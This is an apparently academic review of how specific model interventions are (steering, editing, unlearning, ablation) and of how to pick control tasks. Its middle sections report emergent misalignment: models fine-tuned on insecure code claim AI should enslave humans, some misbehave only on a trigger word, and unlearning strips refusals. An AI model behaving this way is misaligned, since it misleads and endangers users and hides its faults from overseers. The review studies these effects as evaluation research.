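Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, list several studies in which seemingly harmless vectors made models less safe, including *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) by Korznikov and colleagues. They then tried to remove the damage without losing the intended effect. Instead of assuming that the standard refusal direction was to blame, they searched for the direction whose removal helps most. For a direction *r* of length 1, the corrected vector is

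*v*\* = *v* − (*r* · *v*)*r*

The search looks for the *r* that best preserves refusals of harmful requests. The corrected vector must still change the target trait about as much as the original does, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless requests than it did without steering.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. Each figure is an average over three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) and seven test conditions. Three of the conditions used types of adversarial prompt that were absent from the search.

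| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept 105%, 88% and 113% of the original effect on the traits, respectively. Refusals of harmless requests that sound unsafe rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. This substantial improvement suggests that much of the loss of safety comes from a part of the vector that isn't needed to produce the trait. Both Qwen models became safer than they were without steering, which is also a collateral effect under the strict definition of specificity, although it is an improvement.

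Li and Kasneci also tested the search with fewer limits. When Llama-3.1-8B was steered towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) without the limit on false refusals, its refusal rate on harmless requests was 13 points higher than when unsteered. Without either limit, it was 50 points higher, and the trait score fell by 4.2 on a ten-point scale instead of rising by 1.8. The search improved safety but worsened behaviours that it was not required to preserve. The full method protects the behaviours in its objective, but this is no reason to expect other behaviours to stay the same.

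### A matrix of 67 behaviours

Steering studies usually measure only a few behaviours besides the one they target. For instance, in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) steered a model to change how strongly the details of a dilemma sway its moral choices. They checked for side effects on MMLU, HellaSwag and a test of moral judgement, and found losses of 1 to 3 points.

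Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, came much closer to measuring the full matrix of effects. They listed 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions and using analogies to writing secure code and refusing borderline requests, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. The number of vectors that reliably changed their intended behaviour was 52 in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. Each of these working vectors gives a row of the matrix, and all 67 behaviours are columns.

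A side effect of steering can appear only on prompts where the behaviour could occur. For example, a model has little occasion to show empathy when it fixes a sorting function. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing, and borderline-harmful requests. They steered the model at five strengths, within a range that left its text coherent, and sampled four answers per prompt at each strength. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4.

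To fill in one cell of the matrix, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores for each prompt, with steering strength on the horizontal axis. The slope estimates how fast the measured behaviour changes as the steering gets stronger. The entry for steering behaviour *i* and measuring behaviour *j* is

effect of *i* on *j* = (width of the strength range for *i*) × (mean slope over the 96 prompts)

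In an invented example, the strength ranges from −0.05 to 0.05 and the empathy score falls by an average of 4 points per unit of strength. The entry is 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4, the total change in the empathy score across the range.

Each Gemma matrix has 3,432 entries outside the behaviour's effect on itself, and the Qwen matrix has 3,102. If steering had no side effects at all, an ordinary 5% significance test would still flag about 170 entries in a Gemma matrix. Ong and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *k* at which

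*p*ₖ ≤ 0.05 × *k* ÷ *m*

The entries up to that rank count as significant. The aim is to keep false alarms to no more than about 5% of the flagged entries, however many tests there are.

After this correction, 33% of the entries were significant in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. A typical vector changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, although that check covered only six entries of the matrix. One of the largest effects was in Gemma-3-4B, where steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative (volunteering unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points.

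The remaining entries, which cover half or more of the behaviours, may include small changes that the experiment missed, since it could typically detect only changes of about 0.1 points or more. The scores also depend on an AI judge. A second judge from another model family ranked answers very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93, but when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours, the first judge met the study's standard of agreement on only four.

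### One pattern behind many side effects

Many of the side effects have something in common. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix. In such a pattern, every entry is a product of two numbers:

effect of *i* on *j* ≈ *aᵢ* × *bⱼ*

Here *aᵢ* is roughly how much more the model elaborates when it is steered towards behaviour *i*, and *bⱼ* is how much the score for behaviour *j* rises when the model elaborates more. Initiative, worked examples and step-by-step teaching have high values of *b*, while punchy copy and minimal answers have negative ones. A vector that makes the model say more therefore raises the scores for one group of behaviours and lowers them for another.

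This pattern remained after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, so it is not only a result of the judge giving longer answers higher scores on everything. Differences in length accounted for at most 19% of the variance in the effects. The scores for different behaviours also do not all measure the same thing, since the strongest common pattern in unsteered answers explained only 9% to 10% of the variance in scores.

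Ten control behaviours can therefore provide far fewer than ten independent tests. If all ten depend on how much the model elaborates, a vector that doesn't affect elaboration will pass every test but may still change something else. About half of the significant effects were due more to other patterns than to elaboration. These included most of the effects on the main safety behaviours in the Gemma models, whereas in Qwen the effects on those behaviours followed elaboration more closely.

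### Why similar vectors need not have similar effects

Comparing vectors, as Li and colleagues did with the refusal direction, takes much less work than measuring side effects, but it may predict them only weakly. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in effects on behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%.

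One reason the side effects of steering are hard to predict is that they are not symmetrical. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, and nearly all of these pairs passed a stricter retest. The cosine similarity of two steering vectors is the same in either order, so a prediction based on it must get the sign of one effect wrong in these pairs. Side effects were easier to predict for editing and unlearning, where similarity between facts or texts gave a useful estimate of how far damage would spread. Those forecasts concerned only the amount of damage, whereas a forecast for steering must also predict whether a behaviour gets stronger or weaker.

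Similarity to the refusal direction was no better a predictor. Across the 46 to 51 vectors in each model, its correlation with the measured change in refusals was between −0.22 and −0.11, whereas Li and colleagues' results suggest it should be clearly positive. The two studies used different traits and mostly different models. Li and colleagues measured unsafe answers to adversarial prompts, while Ong and colleagues scored how strictly the model refused in ordinary and borderline conversations. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Until someone runs both tests on the same vectors, low similarity to the refusal direction is not good evidence that a vector is safe.

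### Forecasting from the unsteered model

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the steered behaviour and the measured behaviour differently. From 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, they trained two things. One is a linear map *W* that predicts the activation at a later layer from the activation at the layer where steering takes place. The other is a probe *rⱼ* for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the later activation. The forecast is

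predicted effect of *i* on *j* = (*Wvᵢ*) · *rⱼ*

The map estimates what the steering vector becomes by the later layer, and the dot product measures how far the result moves the activation towards behaviour *j*. Because *v* and *r* differ, the forecast effect of steering *i* on *j* can have the opposite sign from that of steering *j* on *i*. The forecasts also cover behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

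For vectors whose effects were not used to set up the forecast, predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39. This was higher than the 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine similarity, but far below the 0.83 to 0.91 that measurement noise would allow. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity scored 66% to 75% on the same test, and its difference from the forecast was not statistically significant.

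The forecast also misses most of the largest effects. Its top tenth of predictions included only 18% to 23% of the effects in the actual top tenth. Listing the behaviours that had changed most under other vectors worked better, although it requires an already measured matrix. Some behaviours, such as initiative, respond to almost any steering. Which behaviour was measured explained 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, while which behaviour was steered explained only 5% to 15%. The forecast can help developers decide which behaviours to measure before deployment, but it cannot replace measuring them.

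### Comparing vectors of equal size

Random directions had only a small effect in the matrix study, which shows that the side effects are not just a response to any disturbance. But a random direction may be too easy a comparison. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared vectors for one task with several other vectors of the same length. The task was translating English words into Spanish in Llama and turning present-tense verbs into the past tense in Qwen.

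Each prompt gave ten examples of the task with the answers shuffled, so they no longer showed what to do. Adding a task vector, built from the average output of selected attention heads on correct prompts, should restore the right answer. The score measures how much the vector raises the probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. A score of 1 means the vector raises it as much as copying in the activations of the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

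| Vector added, all of equal length | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for the task | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Three comparison vectors from real prompts | −0.32 to 0.09 | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| Random vector | −0.32 to 0.09 | 0.18 |

For Llama, the range covers all four comparison vectors together. None of them came close to the task vector, which is good evidence of specificity. In Qwen, all three vectors from real prompts did better than the task vector. The task vector did three times as well as the random one, so researchers who made only that comparison would have called it specific.

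Two of these three vectors are weaker evidence against the claim than they seem, because Shih and colleagues made them from the difference between correct and shuffled prompts for the same task. The third was the vector for a different task, and it also scored at least 0.61. The effect in Qwen therefore did not depend on using the vector for the right task. Shih and colleagues tested only one task in each model, on 64 prompts, so the tasks could explain the contrast as well as the models could.

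The length of the vectors may matter too. In Llama, they were 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's own activations on correct and shuffled prompts, and in Qwen they were 77 times as long. The vectors had almost no effect when Shih and colleagues shortened them to that typical length. Steering at full strength takes a model far from the activations it normally produces on these prompts, so controls measured at a lower strength could miss side effects that appear at the strength a developer uses.

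## Whether tests for collateral effects are too narrow

Many of the collateral effects described so far came to light only when somebody added a control that earlier studies had left out. This suggests a general argument against the usual tests:

1. Most published tests use a few far controls, such as MMLU or a measure of fluency.
2. Collateral effects mostly occur elsewhere.
3. So the tests err in one direction, and make interventions look more specific than they are.

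A collection of striking cases cannot establish this, because researchers are probably more likely to publish a new control if it reveals damage.

### What published tests measure

The clearest evidence for the first premise is about steering. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve papers that introduced steering methods or benchmarks and recorded which kinds of control each included.

| Control | Papers that include it |
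|---|---|
| Fluency of the model's text | 5 |
| General benchmarks | 3 |
| A behaviour related to the target | 1, and another in part |
| The related behaviour under changed conditions | 0 |

Three of the twelve papers used none of these controls. The five that checked fluency did not run general benchmarks, so they could have missed a large loss of knowledge, which can leave fluency intact. The paper counted as a partial case tested whether steering a model to refuse harmful requests also made it refuse harmless ones.

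Goyal and Daumé selected the twelve papers to show a gap in the literature, and all date from 2023 to 2025. The count is therefore good evidence about well-known steering methods, but not about the newest work, such as the study by Ong and colleagues, which measured 67 behaviours.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys work up to August 2026. One of its main findings is that broad scores for retained abilities, which are common, can miss a loss of facts close to the target. This finding is a judgement rather than a count, and the survey's detailed comparison covers only nine studies. Four of the 15 benchmarks it lists focus on knowledge that is close to the target or shared with it, so suitable near controls exist, but the survey does not show how many researchers use them.

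There seems to be no similar count for editing or circuit papers. The closest for circuits is Lin and Liu's (2026) audit of ten interpretability papers in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. In five of them, researchers used a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces a behaviour, to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it. The audit did not record control tasks, but Li and Subramani observe that researchers typically judge circuits by necessity and sufficiency, which involve no second task. The usual problem with circuit papers may therefore be that they have no control tasks, rather than only ones far from the target task.

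Complaints that tests of editing are too narrow are easier to find than counts of how often narrow tests are used. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) argues that developers trust other ways of updating a model more than editing mainly because locality is poorly tested. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, studied edits that teach a model a whole passage instead of one fact. Earlier work on such edits had checked for collateral effects only with MMLU, a control far from the edited content. Xiong and colleagues added a Wikipedia passage on a related subject, a random passage and an unrelated short fact as controls for each edit.

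Seven editing methods tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.6 points on one dataset. On the new controls, the similarity score between the model's answers before and after editing fell from 100 to between 78 and 86. The two falls are not comparable, because the similarity score also penalises harmless changes of wording. The order of the methods is more informative, although the MMLU differences are small enough to be partly chance. AnyEdit lost the most on MMLU but the least on the new controls, so it looked like the least specific of the seven methods on the first test and the most specific on the second.

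Some recent editing papers test much more. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) includes controls for mathematics, following instructions and declining to answer when appropriate. It also tests whether the model can use a new fact in reasoning. But its locality questions concern facts unrelated to the edit, so even a study with many controls may have few that test facts closely related to the edited one.

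### Changes far from the target

Much of the collateral damage from editing and unlearning occurs close to the target, where near controls can detect it. But narrow training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training, so near controls alone are not enough.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave no such answers, and the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same kind of training. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

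Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned but generally still refused harmful requests. Testing for refusal, the most obvious safety control, would therefore have missed the misalignment. They also tested models trained to comply with harmful requests, which did comply but did not become broadly misaligned. Refusal and other kinds of safe behaviour can thus each fail without the other (a double dissociation), so a test of one cannot replace a test of the other.

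In comparison interventions, training on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The spread therefore depends on more than the subject or the code itself. Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intention the answers seem to imply.

Other researchers soon found the same effect with other training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports broad misalignment after training on wrong advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and thirteen datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers,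 and the models trained on good answers showed almost no misalignment.

Unlearning can spread in a similar way. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, trained models to stop refusing requests in one area, then measured refusals in seven. The table gives some of the refusal scores for Mistral-7B.

| Area tested | Original model | Refusals unlearned for cybersecurity | Refusals unlearned for safety |
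|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 |
| Medical and legal advice | 46 | 40 | 17 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 |

Unlearning refusals for safety lowered the bias score by 57 points but MMLU accuracy by only 1.1, so an MMLU control would have missed most of the damage, as would a toxicity control. The cybersecurity intervention caused a large loss on safety but only small losses elsewhere. The effects of narrow unlearning therefore do not always spread widely, and two interventions that use the same method can need different controls.

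### Near in one respect and far in another

The tests for bias and public safety cover different subjects, but both measure refusals. Bias is therefore a far control for safety if we compare subjects, but a near one if we compare behaviour.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the subject of a prompt and the type of request independently. They wrote prompts about medicine, finance and sport that requested advice, tutoring, criticism or a summary, which gave twelve combinations. They trained a model on bad answers from one combination and tested it on all twelve.

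Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other kinds of request. A model trained to give bad financial advice would be more likely to give bad medical advice than to write a misleading financial summary. A researcher who chose controls by subject could test financial summaries, find little change and miss the larger effect on medical advice. Askin and colleagues found the same pattern with artificial data, where they could directly vary how similar the subject and the kind of request were to those in training. Misalignment weakened as either became less similar, but the kind of request mattered more.

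Some requests also leave little room for misalignment. A question about a risky investment can have a plausible but harmful answer, while a harmful summary of a mathematical passage would probably just be a bad summary. Before the test, Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left for misalignment, and prompts with more room had higher rates of it. A control task with little room therefore has a floor effect, meaning its misalignment rate can stay low even if the model is misaligned.

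The format of a question also affects whether a test detects collateral effects. Betley and colleagues asked some models to answer the usual test questions as Python code. This raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including models that had shown no misalignment with the ordinary wording. The most sensitive control therefore resembled the training data in format, though its content was very different.

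Subjects that people see as unrelated may have something in common inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated fields share a small set of directions in a model's activations before any fine-tuning. When the researchers removed these directions throughout training, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use the original model's activations on particular questions to predict how well aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) therefore questions whether the spread of misalignment is unexpected when similarity is measured inside the original model.

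The second premise is therefore only partly right. Damage often occurs in areas the usual controls do not test, but those areas are not always close to the target in subject. MMLU can also miss damage because it tests knowledge of the answers to exam questions. The misaligned models may retain that knowledge even though they now respond differently to people who ask for help.

### Why errors may favour specificity

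A narrow test is not necessarily biased. If researchers picked controls at random, they would sometimes overstate the average damage and sometimes understate it. But three common practices bias the result towards finding that a mechanism is task-specific.

Researchers often use the same controls to develop a method and to report its side effects. Mushtaq and colleagues accepted a version of a model only if its accuracy on five MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3%. Their small MMLU losses are therefore partly a result of this rule, which did not limit how far the bias score could fall. When they added refusals from the affected areas to the training data, Mistral's cybersecurity score recovered from 10 to 69.5, slightly above its original level, but its bias score recovered only from 39.5 to 56.5. Reporting only the MMLU and cybersecurity scores could have made the repaired model look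 almost undamaged.

Average safety scores hide differences, just as average MMLU scores do. Domingues and colleagues compared models that had nearly the same misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. The models differed substantially when scored separately on eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. The ranking of methods can also depend on which scores are averaged. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison of unlearning methods in which leaving out the privacy score reverses the ranking in favour of gradient difference.

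The third practice is to treat a change that is not statistically significant as no change. If accuracy on a control with 100 questions falls from 60% to 52%, and the two scores are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 22 points to a gain of about 6. The fall is not significant, but the true loss could be large. Goyal and Daumé, who criticise others for weak tests of specificity, treated MMLU losses of 7 and 8 points this way. This practice makes a method look more specific when the control set is smaller, because fewer losses reach significance.

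A better test is whether the whole interval lies within a margin too small to matter. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) applies this test to two ways of repairing a misaligned model. Both added good answers about unrelated subjects, such as bicycles and pets, to the training data. In one version, the model that wrote the answers was also instructed to be careful and avoid harm. These instructions changed the rate of misalignment by −0.85 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. That interval lay within the study's margin, so the two versions met the test for equivalence.

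These practices matter most in papers that introduce a method, since their authors want to report few side effects. Researchers who study side effects have the opposite incentive. Other errors, such as faulty reference answers in editing datasets, can raise or lower a score. The third premise is plausible for claims that a new method is specific, but it does not hold for every published measurement.

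### The case for narrower tests

Many collateral effects weaken with distance from the target, as the curves in *RippleBench* show for most unlearning methods. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals hardly changed Mistral's scores for bias or toxicity. If effects usually fade, a few well-chosen controls can support a claim about many tasks that nobody measured. But it is hard to know which kind of distance matters for a given intervention.

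Many side effects are also small, like the typical one in the matrix of 67 behaviours, and most users might never notice them. But a rare and serious failure can produce a small average, so a small average is a better reason to leave out tests of tone or length than tests of dangerous advice.

Some changes are desirable. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), for example, argues that an edit should have ripple effects. A test that counted every change as damage would favour methods that leave contradictions behind.

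Other controls exaggerate the damage. The 20% rate of misaligned answers for GPT-4o comes from a few selected questions and does not estimate how often a user would get such an answer. Domingues and colleagues note that these rates also depend on the judge and on which scores count as misaligned, and that a loss of ability can look like misalignment. Betley and colleagues mention an experiment with wrong answers written by people, in which misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherence. It can also be unclear whether an output is the target behavior or a collateral effect. One of their models wrote a line of web code that displays "join my cult", which could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

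Controls that resemble the training data can reveal changes that ordinary questions miss, as asking for answers in Python does. But few people ask for life advice in Python, so the higher rate in that format is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

The most basic objection to calling a test too narrow is that nobody can test everything. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce a model that is misaligned only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a specific word. No reasonable list of ordinary controls would reveal this. A critic can always name another untested behaviour, so a test is not too narrow merely because it omits one.

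A test can still be too narrow for the claim it is used to support. For unlearning, Xu and colleagues hold that passing a set of tests supports a claim only for the conditions tested. A fluency test is enough to report that steering left a model's text fluent, but calling the same method precise requires controls for related behaviour, which ten of the twelve steering papers lacked.

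## How control tasks could be chosen on principle

Before choosing controls, a researcher has to settle what the claim is. Suppose that a lab ablates five attention heads and a model's accuracy on sums such as 47 + 38 falls from 90% to 45%. MMLU accuracy falls by one point, and ablating five random heads lowers accuracy on the sums by three. The lab announces that "these five heads do arithmetic". The lab is fictional, but many papers offer evidence of this kind. A more principled test of the claim could have six steps:

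1. State the range of tasks that the claim covers.
2. List rival explanations of the result and choose a control that would expose each one.
3. Draw more controls at random from the stated range.
4. Keep some controls away from the method until it is final.
5. Search for failures.
6. Publish the effect on every task, not just an average.

### Stating the range

If the lab's claim is right, ablating the heads should harm arithmetic in general, including subtraction and sums written in words, and should not affect other tasks. The lab can't list every other task, but it can list the ones it means. It might compile 400 kinds of short English question from public benchmarks, leaving out any that require a calculation and any on which the intact model already scores close to chance. The claim would then cover those 400 kinds of question, but not long conversations or questions in French.

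Some tasks are hard to classify. Scaling a recipe for six people is arithmetic, but reading a bus timetable may or may not be. People who have not seen any results should classify such tasks before the ablation. If the lab waits until afterwards, it can call any task on which the model got worse "arithmetic" and any task on which it did not a control. A researcher in unlearning can similarly redraw the boundary of the forgotten subject after seeing the losses.

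### A control for each rival explanation

The drop on sums might occur because the heads matter for reading numerals, for the format of the questions, or for any question of that difficulty, rather than for arithmetic. A good control for one of these explanations shares the relevant feature, such as numerals, but involves no arithmetic. The lab can also keep the arithmetic and remove the feature, for example by asking for "forty-seven plus thirty-eight". The table gives invented results for both kinds of test.

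| What the heads might matter for | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, as claimed | Subtraction | 88% | 47% |
| Arithmetic, as claimed | Sums written in words | 86% | 50% |
| Reading numerals | Copying a phone number | 97% | 95% |
| The question format | Capital cities, in the same layout as the sums | 91% | 90% |
| Any question this difficult | Spelling, matched to the sums in difficulty | 90% | 88% |
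| A sub-skill, judging the size of numbers | Putting years in order | 85% | 63% |
| The topic of mathematics | Defining mathematical terms | 84% | 83% |

Four of the five controls without arithmetic give little support to the rival explanations they were meant to test. The fifth, putting years in order, requires no calculation, yet performance on it still drops 22 points, so the claim is wrong as worded. "These heads matter when a model uses the size of numbers" fits all seven rows, but the lab thought of this label after seeing the results. Testing it requires new controls, such as asking which of two animals is heavier, which involves size without numbers.

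Quirke's test of the clock-time head on two questions with the same operation was a control of this kind. It was meant to expose one rival explanation, that the head carries broad information about the prompt, and it did. A general benchmark would not have served this purpose, however many questions it had.

This step is limited because researchers can test only the rival explanations they think of. The next steps are meant to identify some of the others.

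### A benchmark with built-in near controls

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which every target has several near controls. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. For a city, the attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. An interpretability method has to find a feature inside Llama2-7B that represents one attribute and no others.

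To test a feature for "continent", the researchers give the model a prompt about Paris but replace the value of the feature with the one from a text about Tokyo. If the prompt asks for the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. If it asks which language people speak in Paris, the answer should still be French. This gives three scores:

- Cause = share of prompts about the target attribute where the answer changes to that of the other entity
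- Iso = share of prompts about another attribute where the answer stays the same, averaged over the other attributes
- Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) ÷ 2

Huang and colleagues generally use only questions that the model answers correctly without intervention, which avoids a floor effect. They also test each method on entities or prompt wordings that were absent from that method's training data.

The best method, MDAS, is trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others. It scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new wordings, while a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6% and 46.8%. These Disentangle scores are harder to interpret than the Cause and Iso scores they average, because an intervention that did nothing would score near 0% on Cause and near 100% on Iso, and so about 50% on Disentangle.

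A related method, DAS, is trained only to change the target. Its feature for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. MDAS removed most such effects, but could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the cause lies in the model and not in one method. Continent and language were separable, so a study with language as its only control could have found a clean "continent" feature and missed the effect on time zones.

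Some of these effects may be appropriate. If Paris were in Japan, its people would probably speak Japanese, so changing the country should arguably change the language too. Latitude and longitude are not connected in this way.

RAVEL comes close to the second step of the procedure, but its range is narrow. MDAS also trains on the attributes that later serve as controls, so a high Iso score is evidence about new cities and new wordings, but not about new attributes, such as a city's population.

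### What a random sample of controls can show

Controls for rival explanations are deliberately close to the target, so they say little about the other tasks in the range. For those, the lab can draw tasks at random from its list of 400. Suppose that the ablation affects a share *q* of the tasks. The chance that *n* random draws all miss the affected ones is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with *n* unaffected controls, the 95% upper bound:

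*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Random controls, all unaffected | Upper bound on the affected share |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

These percentages come from applying the formula to control tasks, not from any study of language models. Doctors use an approximation of the formula for complications that have not yet happened. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the upper limit on the risk of a complication, after *n* patients without one, as 3 ÷ *n* for *n* above 30, which is 5% for 60 patients.

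Four unaffected general benchmarks are thus compatible with damage to half of all other tasks, even if the four were chosen at random. Researchers usually choose them because they are well known, so the formula does not strictly apply. The controls for rival explanations don't count towards *n* either, because the lab chose them by hand.

The bound also assumes that the test never misses an affected task. If the test detects only half of them, the bound for 20 controls doubles from 14% to 28%. The bound assumes independent draws, too. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of leaderboards, explains how this assumption can fail in SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in software projects. Tasks from one project share a codebase, which can shift their results together. If the lab drew five benchmarks at random and took four tasks from each, and tasks from one benchmark always reacted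 alike, its 20 controls would provide only as much information as five, and the bound would be 45% instead of 14%. Drawing each task separately from the whole list avoids this problem.

Earlier evidence can also change the conclusion. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that someone who has seen no events should use all the available information, because cautious upper bounds can backfire in later calculations. If earlier studies of similar heads counted as nine more unaffected draws, the bound for four controls would fall from 53% to 21%. But researchers would have to agree on how much weight to give those studies, and studies with lenient controls deserve little.

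A low bound on the share of tasks affected does not rule out serious damage. If the ablation affects 2% of the tasks, 60 random draws have a 30% chance of missing all of them, and those few tasks could be the ones that matter most. Random controls therefore cannot replace controls chosen to test particular rival explanations.

### Treating tasks as a sample

Psychologists have argued for decades about when a result for some items holds for others. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates the problem with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. The first title reports that a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the second that it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but the usual statistics support only the first,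 because they allow for differences between people but not between words.

Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in a 1973 paper. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with words and found that, in extreme cases, the usual tests gave at least ten times as many false positives as they should. Westfall and colleagues looked at 100 randomly chosen brain-imaging experiments and judged that 63 should have allowed for differences between stimuli. When they allowed for these differences in several existing datasets, they found that the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200% in most of them.

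In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extends the argument from stimuli to whole tasks and research sites. Few researchers treat these as samples, although they clearly want their conclusions to hold for other tasks and sites. A paper that measures four benchmarks and reports that "other abilities" are intact is likewise generalizing from tasks it hasn't treated as a sample.

For *n* tasks with *k* questions each, the uncertainty in the mean loss has two sources:

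variance of the mean loss = (variance between tasks ÷ *n*) + (variance between questions ÷ (*n* × *k*))

Asking more questions per task reduces only the second term, so a study can measure the mean loss on its own controls precisely and still give a poor estimate for other tasks. Head X, from the first table of effects, had a mean loss of 24.5 points over six controls. With 1,000 questions per control, the 95% interval for the mean over those six tasks would be about ±2 points. But the losses varied from 1 to 38 points, so if the six were drawn at random from a larger range of tasks, the interval for the mean over that range would be about ±19 points.

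Simulations by Westfall and colleagues show the same pattern with people and stimuli. When stimuli varied moderately, accounting for that variation reduced the standardised effect by an average of 17% in experiments with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. The usual analysis overstated certainty more when there were more participants, because the extra participants reduced the error it included but not the error from variation between stimuli, which it left out.

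Schuurman (2011) summarises a reply to Clark by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who point out that experimenters often match items across conditions instead of drawing them at random, and that careful matching removes much of the bias. This is a fair defence of a matched comparison. In the lab's case, spelling questions matched to the sums in difficulty can test whether difficulty explains the loss, but matching doesn't make them evidence about the other tasks on the list.

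### How small a loss counts as none

The formula for the bound needs a yes or no for each control, but accuracy always moves a little. The lab should therefore choose an equivalence margin before the test, meaning the largest change that it would regard as too small to matter. Suppose that it chooses 5 points. It then computes a 95% interval for the change on each control, which allows three verdicts:

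- If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points, the control is unaffected.
- If the whole interval lies outside that range, the control is affected.
- If the interval crosses −5 or +5, the result is inconclusive.

Researchers usually report every non-significant change as "no effect", which groups inconclusive controls with unaffected ones. Whether a control is inconclusive depends largely on the number of questions. With 100 questions, separate samples for the original and ablated models, and accuracy near 60%, the smallest loss that a standard test would detect four times out of five is about 19 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, it is about 6. Giving both models the same questions makes much smaller losses detectable. If the ablation changes whether the answer is right on a tenth of the questions, 1,000 questions are enough to detect a loss of about 3 points.

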